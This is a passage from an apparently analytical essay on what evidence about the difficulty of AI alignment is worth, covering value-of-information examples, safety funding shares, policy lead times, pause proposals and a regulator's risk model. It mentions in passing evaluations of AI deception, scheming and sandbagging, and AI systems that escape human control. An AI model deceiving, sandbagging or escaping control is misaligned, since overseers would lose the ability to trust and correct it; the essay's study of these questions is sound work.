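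Suppose the optimistic funder thinks a programme costing 10% of the budget is equally likely to produce an alarm that catches 60% of very hard worlds or one that catches 20%. Funding it outright gains only 0.04 points on average, after subtracting the loss of direct work. A preliminary study that took 1% of the budget and revealed which alarm to expect would raise the net gain to 0.24 points, because the funder could drop the programme before paying for it if the alarm would be the weaker one. The study is useful because it can change the decision about the programme, even though it provides no evidence about how hard alignment is.

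For most funders who don't already consider their options almost equally good, finding out how hard alignment is deserves either a serious programme or none, except for cheap preparatory work and a few long shots.

### How much faster research could go

Knowing the true world could also speed up alignment research by letting everyone work on the right approach. This gain is limited even in the extreme case where each difficulty world needs its own approach, all three approaches take the same amount of work, and work on one is useless in the other worlds. If researchers divide their effort according to the probabilities in the main example, the approach for the very hard world gets 20% of it and takes five times as long as it would if everyone worked on it. Under these assumptions, knowing the true world speeds up the work by a factor of one over that world's probability.

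| World | Probability | Effort in proportion to probability | Fixed split with the shortest average time | One approach at a time, likeliest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2 |
| Intermediate | 0.5 | 2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Very hard | 0.2 | 5 | 3.8 | 3 |
| Average | | 3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The last three columns give the time needed as a multiple of the time with full focus on the right approach. The fixed split with the shortest average time divides effort in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, which gives the three approaches about 32%, 42% and 26%. This is slightly faster than dividing effort in proportion to the probabilities themselves, but on average it still takes (√0.3 + √0.5 + √0.2)², or about 2.9, times as long as full focus.

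People have disagreed about whether the greatest possible speed-up is 2, which is one over the probability of the most likely world, or 5, which is one over the probability of the least likely. The factor of 2 applies to someone deciding where to put the next hour. The best choice is the most likely world, which gives that hour a 50% chance of being useful. Knowing the true world would raise the chance to 100%, doubling the expected benefit. The same factor applies to a field with just enough time to finish one approach. The factor of 5 is the time saved if the field has split its effort by probability and the world turns out to be very hard. A funder deciding in advance what the knowledge is worth can't count on that happening.

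The last column shows that a field can do much better than a fixed split if everyone finishes one approach before starting the next. The average wait is then only 1.7 times as long as with full focus, though the wait in a very hard world is three times as long. This assumes that people can move freely between subjects and that adding people to an approach doesn't slow it down. Real research probably falls somewhere between a fixed split and working on one approach at a time.

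Methods that are useful in several worlds shrink the gain further. If half of the work is common to all three approaches and the field does it first, the best fixed split takes about 1.9 times as long as full focus instead of 2.9, and working on one approach at a time takes 1.35 times as long instead of 1.7. If full focus would solve the problem in ten years, a field that took the approaches in order without knowing which world it was in would need 17 years on average when the approaches share no work. A perfect answer would then be worth up to seven years of work, or up to three and a half if half of the work is common.

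The argument dates from 2016 and was originally about unknown details of future AI systems, such as their architecture. It also applies well to choosing between research methods, but it leaves out the possibility that no method will be ready in time. In the three-world example, most of the value of perfect information comes from switching to pause advocacy in the very hard world, and a limit on how much research can speed up does not limit that value.

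### Spreading effort without finding out

One alternative is to fund work suited to every level of difficulty, in proportion to how likely each level is, without first finding out how hard alignment is. Someone who thinks there is a 75% chance that alignment is hard, a 20% chance that it is easy and a 5% chance that it solves itself would put three-quarters of research into the hard case. Someone would then be working on the right approach however hard alignment turns out to be, which reduces the risk of failing because everyone had dismissed that approach as hopeless or unnecessary.

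However, probability alone is a poor guide to the split. If alignment solves itself, the 5% of effort assigned to that case does nothing. Matching effort to probability is best only if each doubling of effort adds the same benefit in every world. If benefits grow in proportion to effort and are equally large in each world, all effort should go to the most likely world. Supporters of the idea accept that the split should also depend on people's skills and on how much time is left, since worst-case research may take too long to be useful.

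Spreading effort also works better for research than for strategy. A funder can pay for interpretability and scalable oversight at once, but a government can't both race to build advanced AI and halt it. If the payoffs in the main example average out, splitting the budget equally between technical research and pause advocacy gives a 0.6375 chance of a good outcome, slightly below the 0.640 from research alone. The split raises that chance in the very hard world but not on average.

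The result changes if the first people in each field achieve more than later ones. Suppose that an even division gives chances of 0.88, 0.69 and 0.30 in the three worlds. The average rises to 0.669, and the value of perfect information falls from 7.8 to 4.9 points. Spreading effort then provides more than a third of the gain that perfect information would have given, so a funder who can do this should spend less on diagnosis, although gaining the remaining 4.9 points still requires finding out which world is the real one.

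### Where safety effort goes now

No published count cleanly divides the field into diagnostic and direct work. The closest category in most counts is evaluation, which means testing what AI systems can do and how they behave.

| Measure | Total | Share that is evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at safety organisations, 2025 | About 620 | About 16% |
| Technical safety research, December 2024 to November 2025 | About 800 links | About 23% |
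| Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants, 2024 | $28 million | 68% |

The staff figures are rough estimates that assign each organisation to a single type of work. The roughly 100 people counted as working on evaluation all belong to the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research. Another 500 people worked on governance, policy and advocacy. The count leaves out many researchers in universities and in companies that don't describe their work as AI safety, and it includes only 15 technical staff at OpenAI.

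The research group Arb's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives a much larger number. It estimates that over 500 people work "in some sense" on improving models' behaviour through repeated adjustments to their training, most of them in the companies' own training teams. If the staff count missed all of these people, including them would cut evaluation's share of technical staff to about 9%. Much of that training also makes models more useful to customers, so it is debatable whether it counts as safety work.

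The research figures come from the same review, which has 183 entries in its list of evaluations. These figures are a poor measure of labour, since the review lists only 18 outputs for the kind of training that employs those 500 people. According to its *Methodology* page, one piece of work can appear in several categories, and the review mostly captures problems people can already write papers about.

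The grant figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*. It is much higher than the others partly because philanthropic grants don't pay for the training teams at large AI companies. It also covers only one funder's spending in one year. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, and that interpretability had received only about $1 million in grants despite much scientific attention.

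Spending has grown since. According to *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is more than doubling its donations in 2026. Testing still attracts new money. In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge, which advises donors, made five grants to strengthen regulators' ability to test frontier models and to make the institutions that use those tests more durable.

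Most evaluations don't measure how hard alignment is. In the *Shallow Review*, only 29 of the 183 evaluation entries are about deception, scheming (secretly pursuing a misaligned goal) or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Adding those on models' awareness of their situation and on properties such as honesty brings the total to 60, about a third of the evaluations and 7 or 8% of everything listed. Many of the others measure abilities, such as knowledge of biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* shows a similar emphasis, with projects on AI agents' hacking skills and on their ability to carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. A funder needs such tests to judge how dangerous a system would be if it were misaligned, but a model could be very capable whether alignment is easy or very hard.

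The category also leaves out a lot of diagnostic work. The review classifies 17 outputs on how bad training on a narrow task can make a model broadly misaligned under "model psychology", and 11 on detecting lies under interpretability. Both groups could reveal something about how hard alignment is.

The only direct count dates from 2022, when Karnofsky knew of fewer than ten people trying to produce research that would substantially change readers' views on how hard alignment is. About 400 people worked on AI safety at the time, so this was under 3% of the field. He thought a convincing answer could redirect huge amounts of talent and money, towards persuasion and coordination if alignment was very hard, or towards helping the most responsible developers move faster if it wasn't. He also raised the idea of a prize, perhaps as large as $1 billion, for a result that greatly clarified the question,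 though he warned that a badly chosen goal would pull people away from better work.

The number has probably grown, since later studies such as METR's review of Anthropic's evidence address parts of the question. But if the share is still only a few per cent, it may be in the range where diagnosis takes effort without changing anything. The easiest way to get beyond that range may be to redirect some existing evaluators, who have the tools and often the access to models. Moving them from tests of ability to sharper tests of alignment would take little away from direct work, though it would reduce what we learn about what AI systems can do, which governments and companies also need to know.

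## When the information comes too late to use

A diagnostic programme can be well staffed and accurate and still be worthless if its answer arrives after the last chance to act on it. Evidence comes too late for an action if the action can't take effect in time to change the outcome. Actions differ in lead time, which is the time between deciding on an action and its taking effect, so the same evidence can be too late for one action and in time for another. Suppose that, one year before somebody could build a system that escapes human control, people learned that alignment was very hard. A company could still cancel its next training run, but it would be too late to train a new generation of researchers.

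In the three-world example, pause advocacy has a 0.40 chance of a good outcome in the very hard world. Suppose delay has cut this chance to 0.15 by the time the alarm sounds. After the alarm, pause advocacy has an overall chance of 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.3675, while technical research still has 0.37, so the funder should stay with research. The alarm is as accurate as before, but it is worth nothing because it doesn't change the funder's choice.

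| Pause advocacy's chance in the very hard world when the evidence arrives | Value of the alarm (points) | Value of perfect information (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.95 | 7.8 |
| 0.30 | 1.75 | 5.8 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 3.8 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 2.8 |

Better accuracy makes up for only a little delay. An early alarm that catches only 30% of very hard worlds and goes off falsely in 10% of the others is worth 1.15 points, while a late alarm that is never wrong is worth 1.0.

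People seldom know how much time is left. Suppose a halt takes two and a half years to arrange, and there is a 25% chance that one year is left, a 50% chance of three years and a 25% chance of five. Evidence that arrives today has a 75% chance of being in time, which falls to 25% if it arrives a year from now. If late evidence is worth nothing, the year's delay cuts the value of the alarm from about 2.2 points to 0.7. Arranging the halt a year faster would bring the value back to 2.2, so preparing the response can be worth as much as speeding up the diagnosis.

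### How long each response takes

| Response | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A company halts its own work | Anthropic's delay of its next training run in 2026 | Almost none once its managers decide |
| State law | California's SB 53, on transparency from AI developers | About 1 year from introduction to taking effect |
| European law | The EU's AI Act | 3 years 4 months from proposal to entry into force |
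| Treaty | The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 3 years 8 months from the report of the ozone hole to taking effect |
| New researchers | A doctorate | About 5 years |

Some of these times don't include earlier work. California's governor had vetoed a broader AI bill before legislators introduced SB 53, and chemists had warned about damage to the ozone layer 11 years before anyone reported the hole. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a day to say hello to another tree.

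Moving people who already work on AI is much faster than training new ones. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to alignment and related projects. A laboratory can therefore respond quickly if evidence shows that more technical research is needed. But a funder who may need diplomats or verification experts has to start training them before knowing whether they will be needed.

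Treaties can also be quick if the groundwork exists. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States settled the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks in July 1963, and it was in force by October. They had been discussing a test ban since the 1950s, so diplomats already knew what an agreement might contain when the Cuban missile crisis provided frightening evidence of the danger.

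### Keeping choices open

Two economics papers from 1974 explain how people should act when they expect to learn more but can't undo some of their choices. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. Preserving it is worth more than a comparison of average benefits suggests, because people who wait can still build later but can't restore the area if they build and then learn it was worth preserving. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Claude Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

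Option value is the extra worth of a choice that people can still change, and it comes from what they expect to learn. Suppose the funder in the example can pay for preparations that keep pause advocacy's chance in the very hard world at 0.40 instead of letting it fall to 0.15. If no evidence is coming, the preparations are worth nothing, because the funder will choose technical research either way. If the alarm is coming, they are worth 2.95 points, and if perfect information is coming, they are worth 5. So the more people expect to learn about alignment difficulty, the more they should pay to keep a halt possible.

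In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked for preparations of this kind in the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the world may need "the option to buy time" but lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, which is a request that doesn't depend on knowing how hard alignment is.

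Halting AI development can also close off options, so option value doesn't always favour slowing down. A country that pauses alone uses up its lead over rivals, and then can't use that lead for a later pause if it finds better evidence that alignment is hard. A permanent ban might stay in force even after evidence emerges that alignment is easy, because laws and the agencies that enforce them are hard to remove.

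In the example, a funder who starts with technical research and hears the alarm too late has a 0.640 chance of a good outcome. A funder who starts with pause advocacy and can return to research at no cost if the alarm stays silent has a 0.6695 chance, so pause advocacy is the better start, even though its average before any evidence is slightly lower. But if the wait cuts research's chance of a good outcome in the intermediate world from 0.70 to below about 0.63, starting with research is better. If the halt becomes permanent, the funder's chance falls to 0.635 and the alarm is again worth nothing. The choice depends on which strategy does less damage to the other while people wait for evidence.

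People who want a pause can plan for this. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing. The plan keeps that option open, though the United States would have lost part of its lead by then.

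### Promising safety before anyone knows the difficulty

Governments may have to write rules before they know how hard alignment is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works out what a regulator could promise in that position. The paper represents alignment difficulty as the unknown productivity of safety research, meaning how much each month of research reduces the danger from every later AI model.

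The model covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A laboratory divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among customers, capability research and safety research. Catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, arrives at this monthly rate:

rate = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

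S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to it halves the danger from a given model.

The numbers come mostly from the AI Futures Project's judgements. At full speed the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The Project judges that outside risk assessment could reduce this chance to 40%. Gan treats this as equivalent to a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match that estimate. At this "fitted" productivity, a month of research with the laboratory's usual 5% of computing power removes 8.3% of all later danger.

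The regulator wants to make two promises. One is a ceiling on the rate of catastrophe, 0.0492 a month, or about a 4.8% chance each month. The other is a deadline, under which no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake the laboratory. The regulator must choose a rule that keeps both promises at every productivity it cannot rule out. Gan finds the minimum time this takes in three steps:

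1. Without safety knowledge, running the final model would be dangerous at a rate of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Cutting the danger 57-fold requires S to reach ln 57, or about 4.05.
2. Putting all computing power into safety research multiplies the share devoted to it by 20, but speeds up learning only about 2.74 times, because returns diminish. The fastest possible learning is therefore 0.0861 × 2.74, or about 0.236 a month.
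3. Dividing 4.05 by 0.236 gives a minimum of 17.2 months.

The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months, so the minimum of 17.2 months fits. But if safety research is half as productive, the minimum doubles to about 34 months, which is too long. The two promises can't both be kept if productivity falls below 17.2 / 30, or about 0.57, of the fitted value. No schedule of slowing or pausing can avoid this limit, because every schedule requires the knowledge.

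Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee success, because the laboratory also needs computing power to develop AI. Gan therefore tests a policy in which the laboratory spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Because computing power has quadrupled by then, development needs only one-eighth of it instead of half, and nearly all the rest can go to safety. Under this policy, the laboratory keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value.

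| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out | What it can promise |
|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No rule keeps both promises |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | The model gives no answer |
| 0.69 | Both promises, if customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services |
| 1 (the fitted value) | Both promises, if customers lose 4.1% |

If the lowest plausible productivity is 0.69, customers get no computing power for the first 30 months. If evidence raises that figure to 1, the laboratory can limit pure safety research to 7.5 months. It then devotes 21% of its computing power to development, 40% to safety and 39% to customers until the period ends.

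The fall from 13% to 4.1% is an unusually concrete measure of what evidence about alignment difficulty is worth. But some of that fall comes from accepting a higher risk of catastrophe. If productivity is at the fitted value, the policy that gives up fewer services leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and the policy that gives up more leaves 2%. A regulator could use the same evidence to increase safety instead of services.

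The regulator needs to rule out low values for the productivity of safety research before it writes the rule, though it doesn't need an exact figure. If it can't rule them out, it has to give up either the ceiling on danger or the dates. Keeping the ceiling would require a delay of 25 months at half the fitted productivity and 52 months at a quarter. A rule that fixed the laboratory's use of computing power would keep the dates but let the danger vary. One such rule, which leaves only 7.7% of computing power for capability research, would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing, because the laboratory would spend longer running dangerous models.

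### When a pause starts to do harm

Gan also calculates when a pause is worth having. During a pause the laboratory adds safety knowledge, but keeps running its current model:

value of one more month = (knowledge gained × danger still ahead) − danger of running the current model

At the start, this is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024, or about 0.117, where 1.386 is the total danger that corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the laboratory resumes the same path after the pause, the value falls as development continues and turns negative at month 15.9. From then on, pausing for another month increases the total danger, because the current model is already dangerous and less of the future remains in which new knowledge can reduce the danger. The value turns negative at month 16.7 if the laboratory also moves its capability researchers' computing power into safety during the pause, and at month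 14.8 if it gives all of its computing power to customers.

Evidence for such a pause that arrived in month 16 would be too late even if the laboratory could stop development at once. Late evidence is a serious danger here because three-quarters of the total risk falls in the last three months, and development before then may look fairly calm. The problem would be worse if alignment were very hard but looked easy until late.

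The result assumes that the laboratory keeps running its current AI model while it waits. Switching that model off would remove most of the harm from waiting, if people could still do it. The analysis also assumes that development eventually continues to the end, and that the danger then stops. It therefore can't be used to estimate the value of abandoning development altogether, which people who expect alignment to be very hard usually recommend.

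A later pause can be better than an immediate one, because stronger models may make safety research more productive and early knowledge may become obsolete. If the only change is that safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, starting at once is still best. If the only change is that half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best start is month 2.1, with almost no gain over starting at once. If both happen, the best start is month 9.2, and a 12-month pause starting then reduces the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for starting at once.

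A regulator that waits for the best moment to pause can also let the danger pass the ceiling. With both effects present and a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, the regulator can keep its promises with a 12-month pause only if the pause starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause doesn't provide enough lasting protection, and a later one begins after the danger has passed the ceiling. Evidence that arrived three months late would miss this window, which is little more than two months long.

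Gan describes the inputs as judgements, not estimates, so the results in months are not forecasts. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. A starting risk below 75% would leave the thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 unchanged if the regulator lowered the ceiling in proportion. If early knowledge stopped protecting later models, keeping both promises could require much higher productivity. The model also leaves out the rival's behaviour and assumes that the laboratory obeys the rule. Its main contribution is showing why the minimum time, the usefulness of a pause and the losses it causes all depend on the same unknown.

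### How much time the current pace leaves

Recent measurements give little reason to count on slow progress. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. At that rate, time horizons would grow about tenfold in a year and more than 2,000-fold in the 40 months that the EU took to get from a proposal to a law in force. The trend may not last that long, but by the time a law takes effect, AI systems may be very different from the ones lawmakers had in mind when they began.

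AI is also speeding up its own development. METR examined this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main finding is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people, less than a year away.

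Forecasters have mostly expected AI progress to take longer than it has. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months took six to 18. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that by March, forecasts made in January for the whole year already looked too conservative.

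People may have more time than METR's trend implies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of that trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If performance on real work improved as fast as performance on METR's tasks, a 33-fold gap would close in about 18 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure is growing much more slowly, so the gap may take longer to close.

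This disagreement greatly affects the value of diagnosis. If powerful AI is many years away, a slow and careful programme can still guide a treaty. If it is one or two years away, the most useful results are ones a company or an existing regulator can act on. Since progress has so often been faster than forecast, a funder should give the shorter timelines substantial weight and not plan only around the most likely date.

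### The pacing proposals of 2026

A slowdown can give people time to learn and respond. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing improvements in AI's capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Amodei thinks the 2023 call for a pause was premature because models then could not act as coherent agents or deceive people. Studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. So a pause can come too early to teach people much, as well as too late to help.

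In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from that month to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

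Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposes a law requiring a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects of these measures. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) also used that model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

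| Measure | Lifland's median estimates | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | – |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later |

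The pretraining delay has such a small effect because other research continues during the wait, and researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland thinks the estimate for the six-week delay is somewhat too low. The results in the two right-hand columns are similar, but they only weakly confirm each other because both come from the same group's model.

These delays are far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain by pacing. Lifland thinks even a year or two would not make the risk very small, and that getting the many years required would take an agreement with China. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

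The criticism is fair about capabilities, but a delay can help safety more than it slows AI. If 100 people spend the six weeks on alignment and security, they do about 11 person-years of work before training begins. Researchers can also test whether a waiting period works in practice. But these measures can't provide enough time for a treaty that nobody has drafted yet.

The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have suggested a different approach. Laboratories would agree on a series of limits, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better.

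If progress accelerated, developers would have less time between one limit and the next in a fixed series. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models, in which the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the next limit were 0.05 below the present level, developers would have more than two years to prepare safeguards at the old rate, but only about four months at the new one.

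Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. If Kaplan is right, a model could become dangerous before its perplexity reached the limit, so the signal to stop would come late. A wider set of measurements could reduce this problem, but it would give companies more to dispute.

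### Deciding in advance

People can react faster by agreeing beforehand which result will trigger which action. Suppose arguing over the alarm reduces pause advocacy's chance of success in the very hard world from 0.40 to 0.25. The alarm is then worth 1.15 points instead of 2.95. A commitment that prevented the argument would add 1.8 points if people were certain to keep it, and 0.9 points if they had an even chance of abandoning it.

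Anthropic said in 2023 that it planned to commit publicly not to develop models beyond a certain capability unless it could meet safety standards. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reports in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the organisers of a November statement criticising the company cited this decision. A company's promise to pause on its own is hardest to keep when rivals are close behind, which is also when reacting quickly would be most useful.

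Anthropic still delayed its next model that November, so a company can stop quickly without a standing commitment. But Anthropic set the higher standard at the time, so outsiders could not have relied on it in advance. Amodei gave an assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but this also leaves the company to decide what evidence would be enough and when it had arrived.

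A commitment is more credible if it binds competitors too, or if someone other than the company enforces it. Amodei proposes giving the government power to block training and releases that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this, but expects that disputed judgements will be unavoidable because the science of measuring the risk is so immature. A law could create the power, the assessors and the appeals process before anyone needs them, so that the government could act on new evidence without waiting for a new law.

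Another way to deal with late evidence is to require developers to stop until they show that the next step is safe. Late evidence then leads to delay, whereas it can lead to catastrophe if developers may continue until someone proves that their systems are dangerous. This rule would be demanding in 2026. METR's reviewers did not think that Anthropic's report could confidently rule out misalignment, so a rule requiring confidence would have stopped a company whose risk they judged to be low. Much of the dispute over such rules is about whether that would have been the right result.

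Rules that don't depend on new evidence avoid the problem of evidence arriving too late. A waiting period, for example, applies to every new frontier model, whatever the tests show. Lifland prefers caps on the computing power used for AI research to rules that depend on developers' safety arguments. But rules that need no new evidence are equally burdensome whether alignment is easy or very hard, so people would still need evidence to decide when to tighten or lift them.

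Advance commitments can also conflict with option value, because a promise to respond in a fixed way keeps people from acting on what they learn later. In the three-world example, two in every five alarms are false, so a promise to halt permanently after any alarm would often be a mistake. A promise to halt for a few months would allow time for a better test. If that test caught 90% of very hard worlds and gave false alarms in 10% of the others, a reassuring result would reduce the probability of the very hard world from 60% to about 14%, and the funder should then return to technical research.

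## Who gains from knowing: private and social value

Even timely evidence does little good if nobody looks for it or those who find it don't share it. The calculations so far have mostly concerned a funder who wants the best outcome for everyone. But AI companies hold much of the evidence about alignment difficulty, and they also care about sales, rivals and their share price. The private value of information is its worth to the party that obtains it, while its social value is its worth to everyone affected.

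### Hirshleifer's result

Economists traditionally argued that people invest too little in discovering things, because a discoverer captures only part of the benefit. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) pointed out that people can also have reason to invest too much, because someone who learns a fact first can profit at other people's expense, even if the fact is of no use to society as a whole.

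The main example is an economy with only one good, corn. Everyone has 100 units now and will have 200 next year if the weather is good or 80 if it is bad. Good weather has a probability of 0.6. Nobody can store corn, but people can trade claims to next year's harvest. A claim to one unit if the weather is good trades for 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim to one unit if the weather is bad trades for 0.5.

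Suppose one person secretly learns that the year will be good. Their claims to 80 units of bad-year corn will pay nothing, but nobody else knows that, so the claims still sell for 80 × 0.5 = 40 units today. Those 40 units buy 40 / 0.3 = 133 more units of good-year corn, for a total of 333 instead of 200. The gain comes entirely from the people on the other side of the trades. If everyone learned the forecast at once, prices would change, but everyone would end up with the corn they started with, so the forecast would be worth nothing to the community because it doesn't change the harvest.

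The result changes if people can use the forecast to produce more. Suppose each person can give up one unit of corn today to grow 2.5 extra units in either a good year or a bad year, but not both. Without a forecast, everyone prepares for a bad year. A public forecast of good weather would lead them all to prepare for a good year instead. But if only one person knew the forecast, that person would still prepare for a bad year, because claims to bad-year corn sell for more. Hirshleifer concludes that when information can improve production, people may spend too much or too little on it.

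Evidence about alignment can improve production, since it can change which systems people build. Hirshleifer also distinguishes foreknowledge of something that time will reveal anyway, such as the weather, from discovery of something that stays hidden unless people look for it. Alignment difficulty has features of both. Time alone won't reveal it, but people who never investigate it may still find out by building a system they can't control.

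### A developer that tests too little

Evidence about alignment difficulty can help everyone AI puts at risk, but the developer that pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a new system has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and a test catches 60% of dangerous systems with no false alarms. Releasing the system benefits society by 40, of which the developer gets 20. If the system is dangerous, releasing it causes a disaster with a loss to society of 1,000, of which the developer bears 50.

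| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Release without testing | 40 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 | 20 − 0.02 × 50 = 19 |
| Test, and release only if there is no alarm | 0.988 × 40 − 0.008 × 1,000 = 31.52 | 0.988 × 20 − 0.008 × 50 = 19.36 |
| Value of the test | 11.52 | 0.36 |

The alarm sounds with probability 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012, and the test misses a dangerous system with probability 0.008. The test is worth 32 times as much to society as to the developer. If it cost 1 to run, the developer would not pay for it, and society would lose a net gain of about 10.5.

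If the developer bore only 15 of the cost of a disaster, it would release the system even after an alarm, because it would still gain 20. The test would then be worth nothing to the developer, and worth nothing to society unless someone else learned the result and could stop the release.

A developer whose managers care about the public may act as if it bore much more of the harm itself, but outsiders can't easily tell how much they care. In *Anthropic*, a set of personal notes from 2023, Matuschak complains that the company's *Core views* did not discuss the incentives of its founders, funders or employees. Matuschak expected all of them to face strong pressure to speed AI up, and thought a claim that they would resist it needed justification.

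### Too much of the wrong evidence

Developers can also spend too much on evidence whose main use is to take business from a rival. Suppose two developers can each spend 10 to find out which training method will work best on larger models, and the first to know takes 30 in profit from the other. If only one looks, it gains 20 and the other loses 30. If both look and are equally likely to be first, each loses 10 on average. Looking leaves a developer 20 better off whatever the other does, so both will look. If customers gain only 2 from getting the better method sooner, the developers together spend 20 to produce a benefit of 2.

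Secrecy can also lead rivals to duplicate each other's tests. Repeating a competitor's test is useful if there is reason to doubt the original result. But two developers who privately run the same test may together learn little more than one would have learned and published.

A developer may also want evidence mainly to reassure customers. In the example, suppose the developer publishes every result, a pass brings it 10 in extra sales, and an alarm costs it 25 on top of the cancelled release. A useless test that every system passes is then worth 10 to the developer, while the real test is worth 9.94 because it sometimes finds a problem. If both tests cost the same and customers can't tell them apart, the developer does better with the useless one. This is true whenever the reward for a pass and the penalty for an alarm add up to more than 30.

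Competition over reputation can make this worse. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run, although knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. An owner who is sure of winning expects to make $90, too little to justify paying for the race alone. But several owners who are each sure of winning will share the cost. Similarly, developers who each believe their own model is the safest might together spend a lot on a public comparison that reveals little about how hard alignment is.

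### Finding out and telling others

A developer that has found strong evidence must still decide whether to publish it. The table shows what the developer could expect from publishing convincing proof that alignment is very hard or that it is easy.

| | Proof that alignment is very hard | Proof that alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Customers may leave, and the developer may have to cancel its next models | Customers trust its products more, but also trust its rivals' |
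| Share price | Probably falls, along with those of other AI companies | Probably rises, though rivals share the gain |
| Liability | If the developer carries on, victims can show that it knew of the danger | Failures become harder to excuse |
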